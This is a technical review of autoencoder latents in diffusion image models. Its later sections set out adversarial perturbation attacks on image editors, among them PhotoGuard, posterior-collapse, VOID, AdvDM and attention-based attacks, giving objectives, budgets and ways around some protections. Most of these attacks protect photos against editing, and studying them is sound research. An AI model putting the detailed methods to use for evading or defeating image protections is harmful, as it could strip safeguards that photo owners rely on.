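Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) provide the clearest measurements in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*. They trained f = 16 autoencoders with 16, 32 or 64 channels, then trained a small and a large diffusion transformer on each autoencoder's latents for 80 passes over ImageNet. The token count was the same throughout. The pixel errors below are calculated from their PSNR scores, and lower is better in every column.

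| Channels | Typical pixel error | Generation FID, small network | Generation FID, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 21.2 | 8.8 |
| 32 | 12 | 31.9 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 10 | 45.8 | 16.5 |

Going from 16 to 64 channels cut the reconstruction error by about a third but roughly doubled the FID of generated images. FID worsened by fewer points with the large network than with the small one, which fits the approach of Stable Diffusion 3, which combined a richer latent with a much larger denoising network. Yao and colleagues point out that this approach takes far more training compute. So although extra channels don't slow down a training step, reaching the same quality can take more steps or a larger network.

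The DC-AE paper reports a similar effect with a commercial autoencoder. In its DiT-XL comparison, the FID was 12.0 with Stable Diffusion's latents and 27.4 with FLUX.1's, although FLUX.1's reconstructions are much more accurate. Part of that gap may come from the training settings, which were taken from the original DiT work. Black Forest Labs tried 15 ways of distributing noise levels during training and found that a bad choice could change the FID by 60 to 86 per cent, depending on the autoencoder. With the best setting for each, it measured an FID of 7.7 for Stable Diffusion and 10.1 for FLUX.1, so FLUX.1's latents were still harder to learn, but by a much smaller margin.

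The conflict has several compatible explanations. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) focuses on the space between latents. Accurate reconstruction is easiest when different pictures have clearly separated latents, so that the decoder can tell them apart. But a denoising network often produces a latent that falls between the examples it has learned. If the latents of two similar cows overlap, a point between them probably decodes to another cow, but if they are far apart, that point may be unlike anything the decoder was trained on.

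*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) focuses on the decoder. A denoising network's training loss weights errors equally in every direction of the latent space, but the decoded image is much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. A latent can therefore produce a sharp reconstruction when it is exact and a poor image when the network introduces small errors.

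These experiments generated pictures from category labels, which is easier to score than editing but involves no source photograph. An editor can copy much of its output from the reference tokens, so a latent that is hard to generate from scratch might cause less trouble in editing. Some evidence suggests that the problem also affects editing, however. *Lens* (2026), which describes a text-to-image model, cites experiments in which too much emphasis on reconstruction favoured low-level detail over semantic structure, and says that this can hurt both editing and generation.

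### Organising the latent by content

Yao and colleagues address this by keeping the channels but controlling how the encoder uses them. They add a loss that compares the latent with the features of a frozen vision model such as DINOv2, which was trained to recognise what pictures contain. One part of the loss compares the two position by position, after a linear map matches their channel counts, and penalises cosine similarity below 0.5. Another part compares pairs of positions, so if DINOv2 assigns similar features to two patches of cowhide, their latents should be similar too. The resulting model is called VA-VAE, short for vision-aligned variational autoencoder.

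With 32 channels, alignment to DINOv2 reduced the large network's FID from 11.2 to 8.4, slightly below the 8.8 of the unaligned 16-channel version. The typical pixel error rose from about 12 levels to 13. With 64 channels, the FID fell from 16.5 to 13.2, still much worse than with fewer channels. Alignment therefore let the latent space hold more detail before generation quality suffered too much, but it did not remove the limit.

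VA-VAE's best published FID is 1.35, and Yao and colleagues report that their system trained 21 times faster than the original DiT. Most of that speedup can't come from the new latent, because they also modernised the transformer and its training. Those changes alone lowered the FID from 19.5 to 7.1 on Stable Diffusion's ordinary latents. When they tested alignment directly, the speedup was at most 2.7 times.

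Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, take the idea further by using the vision model itself as the encoder. They freeze DINOv2 and train only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. Each token has 768 numbers, as many as the colour values in the 16 × 16 block of pixels it represents, so this representation autoencoder (RAE) doesn't reduce the number of values in the picture.

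Standard diffusion transformers did badly on these latents. The small DiT-S reached an FID of 216, compared with 52 on Stable Diffusion's latents, and DiT-XL reached 23, compared with 7. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues trained networks on a single picture, which any reasonable network should be able to memorise. They failed whenever the network's internal width was smaller than the number of values per token, and doubling the depth didn't help.

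They explain this with a lower bound on the training loss. Noise is spread evenly over all m values of a token, and a network of width p can pass on at most p independent directions. It can't predict the noise in the rest. For a single memorised picture, the average squared error is therefore at least

(m − p)/m

With a token size of m = 768 and a width of p = 384, the bound is 0.50, and the measured loss was 0.52. With m = 1,024 and the same width, the bound is 0.625, and the measured loss was 0.65. Once the width matched the token size, the loss fell to between 0.02 and 0.04. The measurements match the bound closely enough to make the explanation convincing, at least for this simplified case. FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 have only 64 and 128 numbers per token, well below the width of even a small diffusion transformer, so this limit can't explain their differences in learnability.

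Zheng and colleagues added a shallow, very wide final section to the network, adjusted the noise levels for the larger tokens and trained the decoder on slightly noisy latents. Their FID then fell to 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. Guidance is a sampling method that uses a second prediction to steer the first. They conclude that RAEs should become the default for diffusion transformers.

For editing, that conclusion depends on how one measures reconstruction. Zheng and colleagues used reconstruction FID, which compares the set of originals with the set of reconstructions. RAE scored 0.49, better than the 0.62 of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. But a reconstruction FID can be excellent even if every face has changed slightly, as long as the changed faces look as natural as the real ones. Black Forest Labs also compared each reconstruction with its own original.

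| Autoencoder | Numbers per token | Typical pixel error | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 16 | 14 | 0.65 | 7.7 |
| FLUX.1 | 64 | 7 | 0.18 | 10.1 |
| FLUX.2 | 128 | 7 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| RAE | 768 | 29 | 0.61 | 3.1 |

RAE's typical pixel error is twice Stable Diffusion's, even though it keeps 48 times as many numbers. It also ranks last on LPIPS and another measure of similarity between individual images. DINOv2 learned to extract what a picture shows, and its training did not require it to preserve the exact shade of each pixel. RAE is therefore attractive for generating pictures but poor for editing somebody's photograph when only the cow should change.

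FLUX.2 combines a larger latent with regularisation that gives it more semantic structure. Black Forest Labs (2025) says it retrained the latent space from scratch to improve both image quality and learnability. By the figures above it improved both, with slightly better fidelity than FLUX.1 and a generation FID of 3.7 instead of 10.1. The company was testing its own product, but it tuned the noise settings separately for every competitor and published the results in which RAE was ahead. It concedes that autoencoders which sacrifice fidelity are still easier to learn.

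Human judges preferred FLUX.2 [dev] to other open-weight models in 66.6 per cent of text-to-image comparisons and 59.8 per cent of edits with one reference image. The autoencoder may have contributed, but these comparisons don't separate its effect from those of the model's new transformer and 24-billion-parameter text encoder.

### Making the decoder less sensitive to errors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, try to make latents more forgiving. In principle, the decoder of a variational autoencoder learns to cope with small errors, because training draws each latent at random around its mean μ with spread s. In practice, the reconstruction loss removes the randomness, because for small s it is approximately

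‖x − D(μ)‖² + s² T(μ)

where T(μ) measures how strongly the decoder's output reacts to small changes near μ. The easiest way to lower the second term is to shrink s. The usual KL penalty, at a weight of 10⁻⁶, is too weak to prevent this. Li and colleagues measured a variance s² of only about 10⁻⁸, so the decoder had practically no experience of inexact latents.

They replace the KL penalty with a term proportional to 1/s², which becomes very large as s approaches zero. If λ is its weight, the two forces balance at

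s = (λ/T(μ))^(1/4)

The spread is therefore smaller where the decoder is more sensitive. If T is 16 times larger at one point than at another, s is half as large at the first point. A further penalty keeps the encoder from making all latent values larger, which would make the rule ineffective.

In a test with a lightweight autoencoder, the new loss lowered the generation FID from 23.1 to 18.9, while the typical pixel error rose from about 11 levels to 12. Strengthening the KL penalty to a weight of 1 produced almost the same average variance as the new loss, but the FID remained at 23.2 and the pixel error reached 14. The amount of randomness alone therefore can't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues attribute it to how the spread adapts to the decoder. This is plausible, but the KL penalty also restricts the means, which may make its results worse.

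The method also helped VA-VAE, lowering its FID from 19.9 to 15.5 in a short training run, and a fully trained system reached 1.18. Li and colleagues tested generation on ImageNet, but not editing. They were addressing errors that the denoising network makes in the latent. An encoder attack instead starts from a changed photograph, and a tolerant decoder does not stop the encoder from assigning that photograph a very different latent.

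### Reducing the number of tokens

DC-AE aims to reduce the computation needed for high-resolution images. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder design reconstructs images poorly at high downsampling factors. On 256-pixel images, its reconstruction FID worsens from 0.9 at f = 8 to 28.3 at f = 64. The decline isn't simply due to a smaller latent, because reconstructions still got worse when channels were added to keep the total number of latent values constant.

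That is odd, because each additional halving of the grid could move the values of four neighbouring positions into the channels of one without losing anything. The deeper networks contained everything the shallower ones did and still performed worse than this rearrangement, so the developers concluded that the problem was in training. Their encoder does the rearrangement through fixed shortcuts, averaging channels where there are too many, and the trained layers learn only corrections to it.

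Training the autoencoder on small images and using it on large ones caused another problem. At f = 64, the reconstruction FID rose from 0.50 at 256 pixels to 7.40 at 1,024, while at f = 8 it improved. Briefly retraining the middle layers on large images solved this. Adversarial training comes last and adjusts only the end of the decoder, so it can sharpen details without changing the latent.

At 512 pixels and f = 64, DC-AE had a reconstruction FID of 0.22, compared with 16.84 for the older design. In a large diffusion transformer, replacing Stable Diffusion's latents with DC-AE's made training 17.9 times faster and sampling 19.1 times faster. FID improved from 3.55 to 3.01 with guidance but worsened from 11.0 to 14.0 without it. The f = 32 version had better FID both with and without guidance, but the speedup was only about 4.5 times.

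The comparison with FLUX.1 is less favourable for editing. On 256-pixel images, DC-AE at f = 32 has a typical pixel error of about 16 levels, slightly worse than Stable Diffusion's 14 and more than twice FLUX.1's 7. Its developers show reconstructions in which small text and faces still look good, but they tested generation, not editing. A service that produces new illustrations might accept that loss for a fourfold increase in speed, but one that retouches portraits probably wouldn't.

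### Working without an autoencoder

Transformers have also reduced the compute that pixel-space models need. A transformer can cut the photograph into 16 × 16 pixel patches and treat each patch as a token. A 512 × 512 image then gives 1,024 tokens, the same number as in Kontext, so a denoising step in a transformer of the same size would take about as much compute. Rombach and colleagues measured their large saving in 2021 against a U-Net that processed every pixel position.

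Each patch has 768 colour values, as many as an RAE token, so the remaining difficulty is learnability. The DC-AE paper tested how well patches can replace an encoder by giving a small transformer 64 tokens per image, produced in different ways. Leaving compression to the patches was clearly worse in that network, with an FID of 125 when the transformer packed 8 × 8 positions of Stable Diffusion's latent into each token, compared with 67 when DC-AE did all the compression.

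Li and He's *Back to Basics* (2025) handles large pixel patches by changing what the network predicts. Noise and velocity fill every direction of the patch, the case Zheng and colleagues' lower bound covers, but natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Li and He therefore train a plain transformer to predict the clean image directly, without an autoencoder or a pre-trained vision model. Their experiments cover ImageNet generation but not instruction-based editing.

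SDEdit, from 2021, edited pixels directly, but Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 and FIBO Edit all use an autoencoder. A pixel-space editor would avoid the autoencoder's round-trip error and would not have to compress small print into a handful of latent values. But its denoising network would still generate the whole output, so without a mask it could change a face the user wanted to keep.

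## Attacking the encoder

In an encoder attack, the owner of a photograph changes its pixels so that the encoder produces a misleading latent. The denoising network then starts from that latent, although its weights and the prompt are unchanged. Later papers use the version published by Salman and colleagues as a baseline and call it PhotoGuard.

### A grey image as the target

The attack needs a target latent. Salman and colleagues suggest the latent of a plain grey image, which has no content to edit. They then look for the perturbation that brings the latent of the photograph closest to this target:

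minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The search uses ordinary PGD with 200 steps and a budget of 16/255. For the photograph of the white cow, each step encodes the current picture x + δ, computes the squared distance between its latent and z_target, and backpropagates through the encoder to find which way to change each colour value to reduce that distance.

The owner then publishes x + δ. People still see a white cow on a beach, but the picture's latent is now closer to that of a grey rectangle. A reimplementation should follow the formula rather than the paper's pseudocode, because the pseudocode as printed subtracts the perturbation from an already perturbed picture in every round, so the total change can exceed the budget.

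A simplified linear example, not based on any real encoder, shows why invisible changes can move a latent so far. Suppose one latent value is a weighted sum of the 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 colour values in its block. Every weight has size 0.05, with a plus or a minus sign, colours run from 0 to 1, and the budget is 8/255. The attacker raises each colour value with a positive weight and lowers each one with a negative weight, so that all 192 contributions add up:

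192 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.30

If the changes have random signs instead, most contributions cancel out, and the typical shift is

√192 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.02

In a latent with a standard deviation of 1, the aligned changes move a value by almost a third of a standard deviation, while the random ones hardly move it. This fits the earlier finding that random noise of the same strength left edits almost unchanged.

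The example makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is. Stable Diffusion's latent has four values at each position, and all four depend on the same colours. If their weights have unrelated signs, a change that moves one value the right way may move another the wrong way, and the best compromise shifts each by only about 0.11. Real encoders are also nonlinear, and each latent value depends on pixels outside its own block.

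### No prompt and no denoising network

The objective contains only the photograph, the encoder and the target, so the owner doesn't have to guess the prompt, and one perturbation has to work for every prompt.

Attacking only the encoder saves most of the computation because it leaves out the denoising network. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024) report in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* that the encoder has 3.39 per cent of the model's parameters. On a consumer graphics card, 40 steps of their encoder attack took 5.9 seconds and 6.7 GB of memory for a 512-pixel image, and 24.7 seconds and 22.3 GB for a 1,024-pixel image. PhotoGuard's encoder attack also needs one forward and one backward pass through the encoder per step, so its 200 steps would take about half a minute at 512 pixels. By contrast, Salman and colleagues' attack on the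 full diffusion process ran into memory problems on a 40 GB data-centre processor until they shortened it.

Several models may also use the same encoder or closely related ones. According to Guo and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder, even though their denoising networks differ.

### What happens to the edits

Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using various photographs and prompts. They used FID to measure the difference from edits of the unprotected photographs, so a higher FID means better protection. The FID was 130.6 for the encoder attack and 82.57 for random noise of the same strength.

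The random-noise FID of 82.57 is surprisingly high, given that those edits looked almost identical to the unprotected ones. A likely reason is that FID is unreliable with only 60 pictures per set. The encoder attack's score should therefore be compared with 82.57 rather than zero. The attack also changed the edits more than random noise did when measured by PSNR, which compares each edit with its unprotected counterpart. The average PSNR scores correspond to a typical pixel difference of about 28 levels for random noise and 46 for the attack.

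A large difference from the unprotected edit doesn't prove that the edit failed. *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the prompt "Let the person wear a hat". One protected portrait comes out with a green hat, so the protection failed. PSNR still ranks it as better protected than a portrait on which the edit did fail, because the hat is a different colour from the one in the unprotected edit.

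When Salman and colleagues perturbed the photograph of two men watching tennis and asked for a wedding, the editor still followed the prompt and produced two men in wedding suits, though with visible artefacts. An encoder attack can keep the editor from using the source photograph, but it doesn't block the prompt, which reaches the denoising network through cross-attention rather than the image encoder. Salman and colleagues designed their diffusion attack to make the editor ignore the prompt as well.

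That may be enough for an owner who mainly fears impersonation, but not for one who wants to prevent the scene from appearing at all.

### Pushing the latent away from the original

An encoder attack can also do without a target. The untargeted version maximises the distance from the original latent:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖² within the budget

The attacker no longer controls where the latent ends up, but moving it away from the original in any direction is enough. The search has to start from a small random perturbation because at δ = 0 the two latents are identical and the gradient is zero.

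EditShield, a 2023 method for protecting photographs from editors that follow instructions, takes this approach. It appears to use the following objective, where x_p is the perturbed photograph:

maximise [average over f of dist(E(f(x_p)), E(x))] − β‖x_p − x‖²

Here f is a random transformation of the picture, and averaging over many transformations favours perturbations that survive them. The second term replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the total size of the change, and β sets its weight. Wang and colleagues give this formula and attribute it to PhotoGuard, but it fits EditShield better because it has neither a target nor a fixed budget. They also describe EditShield's latent loss as untargeted and say the method has no default budget.

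Wang and colleagues, who developed FaceLock, compared these attacks on InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions. They used 25 instructions and portraits from a set of 2,000. Every method except EditShield ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.02, which is about 5/255 if colours run from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Agreement with the instruction | LPIPS from the unprotected edit | Face similarity to the source |
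|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | – | 0.83 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 0.108 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| EditShield | 0.110 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Untargeted encoder attack | 0.116 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| FaceLock | 0.114 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The first column measures how well the change from source to edit matches the text. None of the attacks lowers it much, so the wedding suits weren't peculiar to one photograph or one editor. Giving the attack a target also makes little difference. PhotoGuard changed the edits slightly more, and the untargeted attack disguised the face slightly better. But the gap between face scores of 0.59 and 0.56 means little, because the scores vary widely between pictures, with standard deviations around 0.25.

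PhotoGuard protects faces much less when the instruction concerns only the background, a weakness that matters for impersonation and that the averages don't show. It lowered face similarity from 0.85 to 0.48 for instructions about facial features, but only from 0.90 to 0.84 for instructions about the background. Somebody can therefore move the person in a portrait to a beach and get nearly the same face. EditShield did a little better on backgrounds, with a similarity of 0.77.

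FaceLock targets the face directly. It encodes and decodes the perturbed portrait without any denoising, and adjusts the perturbation until the decoded face scores low for similarity to the original on a face-recognition model. It also increases the difference in general visual features. On background edits, FaceLock reduced face similarity to 0.36. The autoencoder is essential to this method. When Wang and colleagues optimised against the face-recognition model alone, the edits hardly changed, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.38 when they included the autoencoder.

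### Attacking the encoder's distribution

E(x) has so far stood for a single latent, but the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread s, and an editor can turn these into a latent in two ways. It can take the mean, z = μ, or draw a sample, z = μ + s·n, where n is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The choice barely matters for an ordinary photograph, because Li and colleagues measured a variance of about 10⁻⁸, which means a sample differs from the mean by roughly 0.0001.

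Guo and colleagues attack both outputs. Their method imitates posterior collapse, a failure in VAE training in which the encoder outputs the same distribution for every picture and the latent carries no information. The loss is the KL penalty from autoencoder training, with the target variance changed from 1 to v and the result summed over all latent values:

L = ½ Σ [(μ² + s²)/v − 1 + ln(v/s²)]

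The main version of the attack sets v = 10⁻⁸ and minimises L, which pulls the means and variances towards zero.

In practice, the attack acts almost entirely on the mean. For a latent value with μ = 1 and s² = 10⁻⁸, the term μ²/v is 100 million, while s²/v is 1. The attack therefore works much like PhotoGuard with an all-zero target latent, and it doesn't depend on whether the editor samples.

Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The values measure how much the edits differ from edits of the untouched photographs, so higher values mean more disruption.

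| Prompt | LPIPS, PhotoGuard | LPIPS, posterior collapse | FID, PhotoGuard | FID, posterior collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.62 | 148 | 135 |
| Caption of the photograph | 0.56 | 0.60 | 91 | 69 |
| "add some snow" | 0.57 | 0.62 | 128 | 154 |
| "apply sunset lighting" | 0.58 | 0.64 | 152 | 115 |
| "make it like a watercolor painting" | 0.55 | 0.60 | 112 | 130 |

Posterior collapse is the stronger attack for all five prompts when measured by LPIPS, but for only two when measured by FID. The two measures can disagree because LPIPS compares each edit with its own counterpart, while FID compares the sets as a whole. In one example, edits of a pineapple photograph came out as rubble, meaningless patterns or trees. A convincing tree looks very different from a pineapple, but it doesn't make the set look less natural.

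The perturbed latent must still contain much of the picture, so "collapse" is too strong a word for what happens to it. When Guo and colleagues encoded and decoded the perturbed photographs without editing them, the PSNR corresponded to a typical pixel error of about 21 levels, compared with 19 for PhotoGuard and 9 for untouched photographs. Replacing a typical photograph with a single flat colour would give an error of very roughly 60 levels.

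The reverse attack, maximising L with v = 1, kept the edits closer to the original photograph. With "add some snow", the average LPIPS from the original was 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the main version. In the paper's example, no snow appeared, although the picture had watermark-like artefacts. This attack might suit an owner who wants the edit to have no effect but doesn't need it to produce nonsense.

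Guo and colleagues say the reversed attack works by driving both the means and the variances towards infinity, but the formula doesn't support this for the variances. When s² is below 1, L increases as s² shrinks, so a gradient search that starts near 10⁻⁸ makes the variance even smaller. The effect probably comes from the means in this version too.

### Turning the latent into noise

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, attack the variance itself. The encoder part of their method maximises the sum of all the spreads:

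maximise Σ s(x + δ) within the budget

If the spread s becomes much larger than the mean μ, a sampled latent is mostly random noise and contains almost no information about the photograph. Starting from 0.0001, the spread has to grow many thousandfold. This is easier because VAE encoders usually output the logarithm of the variance, so adding 18 to that output multiplies the spread by about 8,000. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes full steps even while the spread and its gradient are tiny. Qiu and colleagues chose to target the variance output because they had measured it to be much more sensitive to pixel changes than the mean.

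A noisy latent should damage an edit more thoroughly than a grey one. At each step, the denoising network removes noise of a scheduled size, and the encoder's noise adds to that. Qiu and colleagues found that about a fifth of any change to the latent survives at step 700 of 1,000. A spread of 10 would then add noise of size 2 to scheduled noise of about 1. The network would remove too little, leaving the rest in the finished picture.

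The results fit this explanation. On Stable Diffusion, the edits looked like pure random noise. The attack also worked when the editor added a lot of noise at the start, which normally hides a perturbation. At step 900, the attack's FID was 306, while the FIDs of two of the strongest earlier methods, which both target the denoising process, had fallen to 10 or less.

The complete method adds a second loss, computed with the denoising network, that weakens the prompt's influence on the network's predictions. A mask restricts the changes to the half of the picture where people are least likely to notice them. The search also keeps a separate best score for each range of noise levels, so that one lucky random draw doesn't determine the result. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 8/255, the procedure took 3.8 minutes and 10 GB of memory on an A100.

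Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on faces, objects and paintings with three editing methods: SDEdit, inpainting, and ControlNet, which adds guidance such as outlines or poses. The attack's average FID was 326, compared with 161 for the best earlier method, 49 for Glaze and 6 for random noise. Glaze steers the encoder towards a misleading latent, much as PhotoGuard does. These figures can't be compared with those of Salman and colleagues, where random noise scored 83.

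VOID also stopped the editor from following the prompt. The score for how well each picture matched its text was 18.8 with VOID, compared with 26.6 with random noise and 27.3 with Glaze. In the latent space, VOID reduced the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed latents to almost zero, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Earlier perturbations left it at about 0.65.

Nearly all of this effect comes from attacking the encoder. With the variance loss alone, the FID for editing was 318. Adding the loss on the denoising network lowered it to 308, and the complete method scored 306. The second loss did make the perturbation work better on two other models, and the mask made it harder to see. The LPIPS between the perturbed and original photographs was 0.10 with the complete method and 0.18 with the variance loss alone.

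### Editors that ignore the variance

A variance attack depends on the editor drawing a sample. If the editor takes the mean instead, even a very large variance has no direct effect. The software determines which method is used, not the trained weights, so two programs that run the same model can differ. An owner who relies on a variance attack has to check the code of each editor that might be used.

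Qiu and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence of which editors sample. The attack turned the Stable Diffusion edits into pure noise, as one would expect from sampling, so those editors probably sampled. The attack was much weaker on FLUX.1 Kontext and on FLUX.2 Klein, another model in the FLUX.2 family, with FIDs of 105 and 87. Those edits had wrong colours and distorted content but didn't turn into noise.

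An editor that takes the mean might behave this way, although a perturbation that raises the spread is likely to disturb the mean as well, because the encoder computes both largely from the same layers. Poor transfer would explain the result equally well, since Qiu and colleagues built the perturbations with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the FLUX models have different encoders. Running the same perturbed photographs through one editor twice, once with sampling and once with the mean, would show whether taking the mean is the cause.

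The answer also determines how easily someone can get around VOID. Qiu and colleagues tested an opponent who retrains the whole editor, including the encoder, with a penalty that pulls the variance back towards its usual target. The retraining took about 79 GB of memory and roughly two hours, and the edits were still badly blurred. Taking the mean requires only a small code change and no training. This countermeasure doesn't work against PhotoGuard or the posterior collapse attack, because they move the mean.

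## Attacking the denoising network

A denoiser attack differs from an encoder attack only in its objective, which the attacker computes from the denoising network's noise estimate, its attention weights or the finished picture. Because the prompt guides this network, a denoiser attack might prevent the model from making the requested change as well as from using the source photograph.

### Raising the prediction error

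Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted to protect painters from people who train a diffusion model on their work and then generate new pictures in the same style. Their method, AdvDM, reuses the loss that trained the denoising network. Training lowers that loss by changing the weights. AdvDM leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the picture:

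maximise the average of ‖n − n_θ(z_t, t)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where z_t = α_t E(x + δ) + σ_t n

The average runs over too many time steps and draws of the noise n to compute in full, so AdvDM samples them and optimises on different noisy latents in turn. Each PGD step backpropagates the gradient through the denoising network and then the encoder to the pixels.

An error in the noise estimate becomes an error in the picture. Putting the noising formula into the estimate ẑ of the clean latent gives

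ẑ = z + (σ_t/α_t)(n − n_θ)

With α_t = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8, a noise estimate that is wrong by 0.3 moves the estimated latent by 0.4.

A high loss doesn't guarantee a bad edit, however. Suppose the perturbation shifts the latent by Δ, and the network removes the shift and estimates the latent of the original photograph. Its noise estimate then differs from the true noise by α_tΔ/σ_t. The loss that AdvDM maximises therefore rises even though the network has undone the attack. Testing whether the method works requires looking at the finished edits. *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which edits of pictures protected with AdvDM tended to come out contorted and full of stray colours.

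### Choosing the finished picture

PhotoGuard's diffusion attack avoids this problem because its objective is the output of the editor. Salman and colleagues write f for the whole process of encoding, denoising and decoding, and solve

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x_target is a grey picture or random noise. The function f includes the prompt, so the perturbation has to overcome the prompt's influence too. In the tennis photograph, the wedding suits that had survived the encoder attack disappeared.

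The drawback of this attack is that the owner has to run an edit while optimising, and so has to guess how someone will edit the photograph. Xue and colleagues say they left the attack out of their comparison partly for this reason and partly because of the computation it requires.

This attack takes a lot of memory and computation because the denoising is repeated. Each step starts from the latent produced by the step before, so the derivative of the finished picture with respect to the photograph is a product with one factor per step. Computing each factor requires the values inside the network at that step, and the computer has to store them all until the backward pass begins. With 100 denoising steps, it has to store the values from 100 runs of the network. The 200 PGD steps would then take 20,000 forward runs and 20,000 backward runs for one photograph.

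Salman and colleagues ran out of memory, so they backpropagated through only a few denoising steps. Using four steps, for example, would cut both the memory and the number of runs by a factor of 25. They therefore computed the gradient for a shorter process than the one the editor will run, but the perturbations still worked. Over the same 60 edits, the diffusion attack scored an FID of 167.6, compared with 130.6 for the encoder attack. The typical pixel difference from the unprotected edit was 53 levels with the diffusion attack, up from about 46 with the encoder attack.

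The edits also matched their prompts less well than edits of unprotected images, as measured by a model that compares pictures with text. Salman and colleagues ran this check only on the diffusion attack and on random noise. The result supports their claim that the attack weakens the prompt's influence, but it doesn't show how much of this effect an encoder attack would also have produced.

The attack has not carried over to newer editors. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) worked with FLUX.2 and judged the attack impractical because the model's denoising network has 32 billion parameters.

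### Leaving out the network's gradient

AdvDM needs only one run of the network per PGD step, but Xue and colleagues still found it too demanding for individual users. They start from the chain rule, which splits AdvDM's gradient into three factors (up to a weight that depends on t):

∇L ∝ (n_θ − n) · ∂n_θ/∂z_t · ∂z_t/∂x

The left factor is the network's error. The middle one, the Jacobian, describes how the noise estimate reacts to changes in the noisy latent, and the right one describes how the noisy latent reacts to changes in the pixels. Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian, because it requires a backward pass through the denoising network. Xue and colleagues leave it out:

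∇L ≈ (n_θ − n) · ∂z_t/∂x

The network still runs forwards once to produce its error. The program then passes that error straight to the encoder's backward pass, as if it were the gradient at the latent. Poole and colleagues introduced this approximation in 2022 as score distillation, and found the network's Jacobian unstable at low noise levels. It halved memory use and doubled the speed for Xue and colleagues, who report no loss of protection and, in some tests, a gain. They also have a theoretical reason for the shortcut, since they think the encoder is the vulnerable part in these attacks.

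Rearranging the formula for ẑ shows what the shortened gradient does:

n_θ − n = (α_t/σ_t)(z − ẑ)

Raising the loss pushes the latent z directly away from the network's estimate of it. The search now uses the network to find the direction of a more typical latent and moves z the opposite way, instead of looking for inputs on which the network makes large errors.

The same formula may explain a result that surprised Xue and colleagues. They reversed the sign to minimise the loss, which should improve the network's predictions. This also protected pictures, by blurring the edits, and the perturbations were harder to see because they followed the edges in the picture. With the sign reversed, the latent moves towards ẑ, and estimates made from heavy noise contain little fine detail. If both raising and lowering the prediction error can spoil an edit, the size of the error probably doesn't determine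 whether the edit fails.

### What changes with reference tokens

All these attacks are designed for editors that add noise to the latent of the source photograph and then remove it. FLUX.1 Kontext instead starts from pure noise and takes the photograph as clean reference tokens, so attacking its denoising network depends on whether a perturbed reference can make the network denoise incorrectly.

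Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, tried the obvious adaptation, which they named Diff-PGD. For each prompt, the editor first edits the clean photograph, and the latent of that edit, z*, becomes the correct answer. In the form that Abdel Magid and colleagues later used, the attack is

maximise ‖v_θ(z_t, E(x + δ), y, t) − (n − z*)‖², with z_t = (1 − t)z* + tn

where y is the prompt and v_θ is the velocity that the network predicts. (The original paper prints z_t − z* in place of n − z*. That equals t(n − z*), which is nearly the same at the high noise levels used here.)

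This failed on Kontext. The edits showed slight blur and odd lighting, but the face remained recognisable. For portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, face similarity to the source fell only from 0.79 to 0.68. Concentrating the attack on the noisiest time steps, where the reference has the most influence, didn't help. Shen and colleagues then manually deleted the attention from canvas tokens to reference tokens, and the output depended only on the text. They concluded that an attack should target the attention weights rather than the final error.

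If a, b and r are a canvas token's total weights on text, canvas and reference, its softmax row satisfies

a + b + r = 1

Suppose a token's row is 0.2 for text, 0.5 for canvas and 0.3 for reference. Deleting the reference and rescaling the rest gives 0.29, 0.71 and 0, so the text's share rises even though the prompt is unchanged.

A perturbation affects these weights indirectly, by changing the reference tokens and therefore the scores that go into the softmax. If every reference score drops by 3, the row becomes about 0.28, 0.70 and 0.02. If every reference score rises by 3, it becomes about 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90, and the prompt loses most of its direct influence on that token.

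### Lower, raise or spread the attention

Three methods use this row in three different ways. DeContext, which Shen and colleagues published in December 2025, lowers the attention to the reference:

maximise 1 − r̄

where r̄ is the average of r over canvas tokens, attention heads and transformer blocks. Shen and colleagues want the editor to produce a realistic picture of somebody else.

Copying-as-Defense, from October 2026, does the reverse:

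maximise −average of (1 − r)²

Abdel Magid and colleagues want the canvas to reproduce the reference instead of changing it. Squaring 1 − r focuses the search on tokens that still attend elsewhere. A token with r = 0.1 adds 0.81 to the penalty, while one with r = 0.9 adds 0.01. A small face that doesn't attend to the reference therefore still adds noticeably to the penalty, even when a large background already attends to it.

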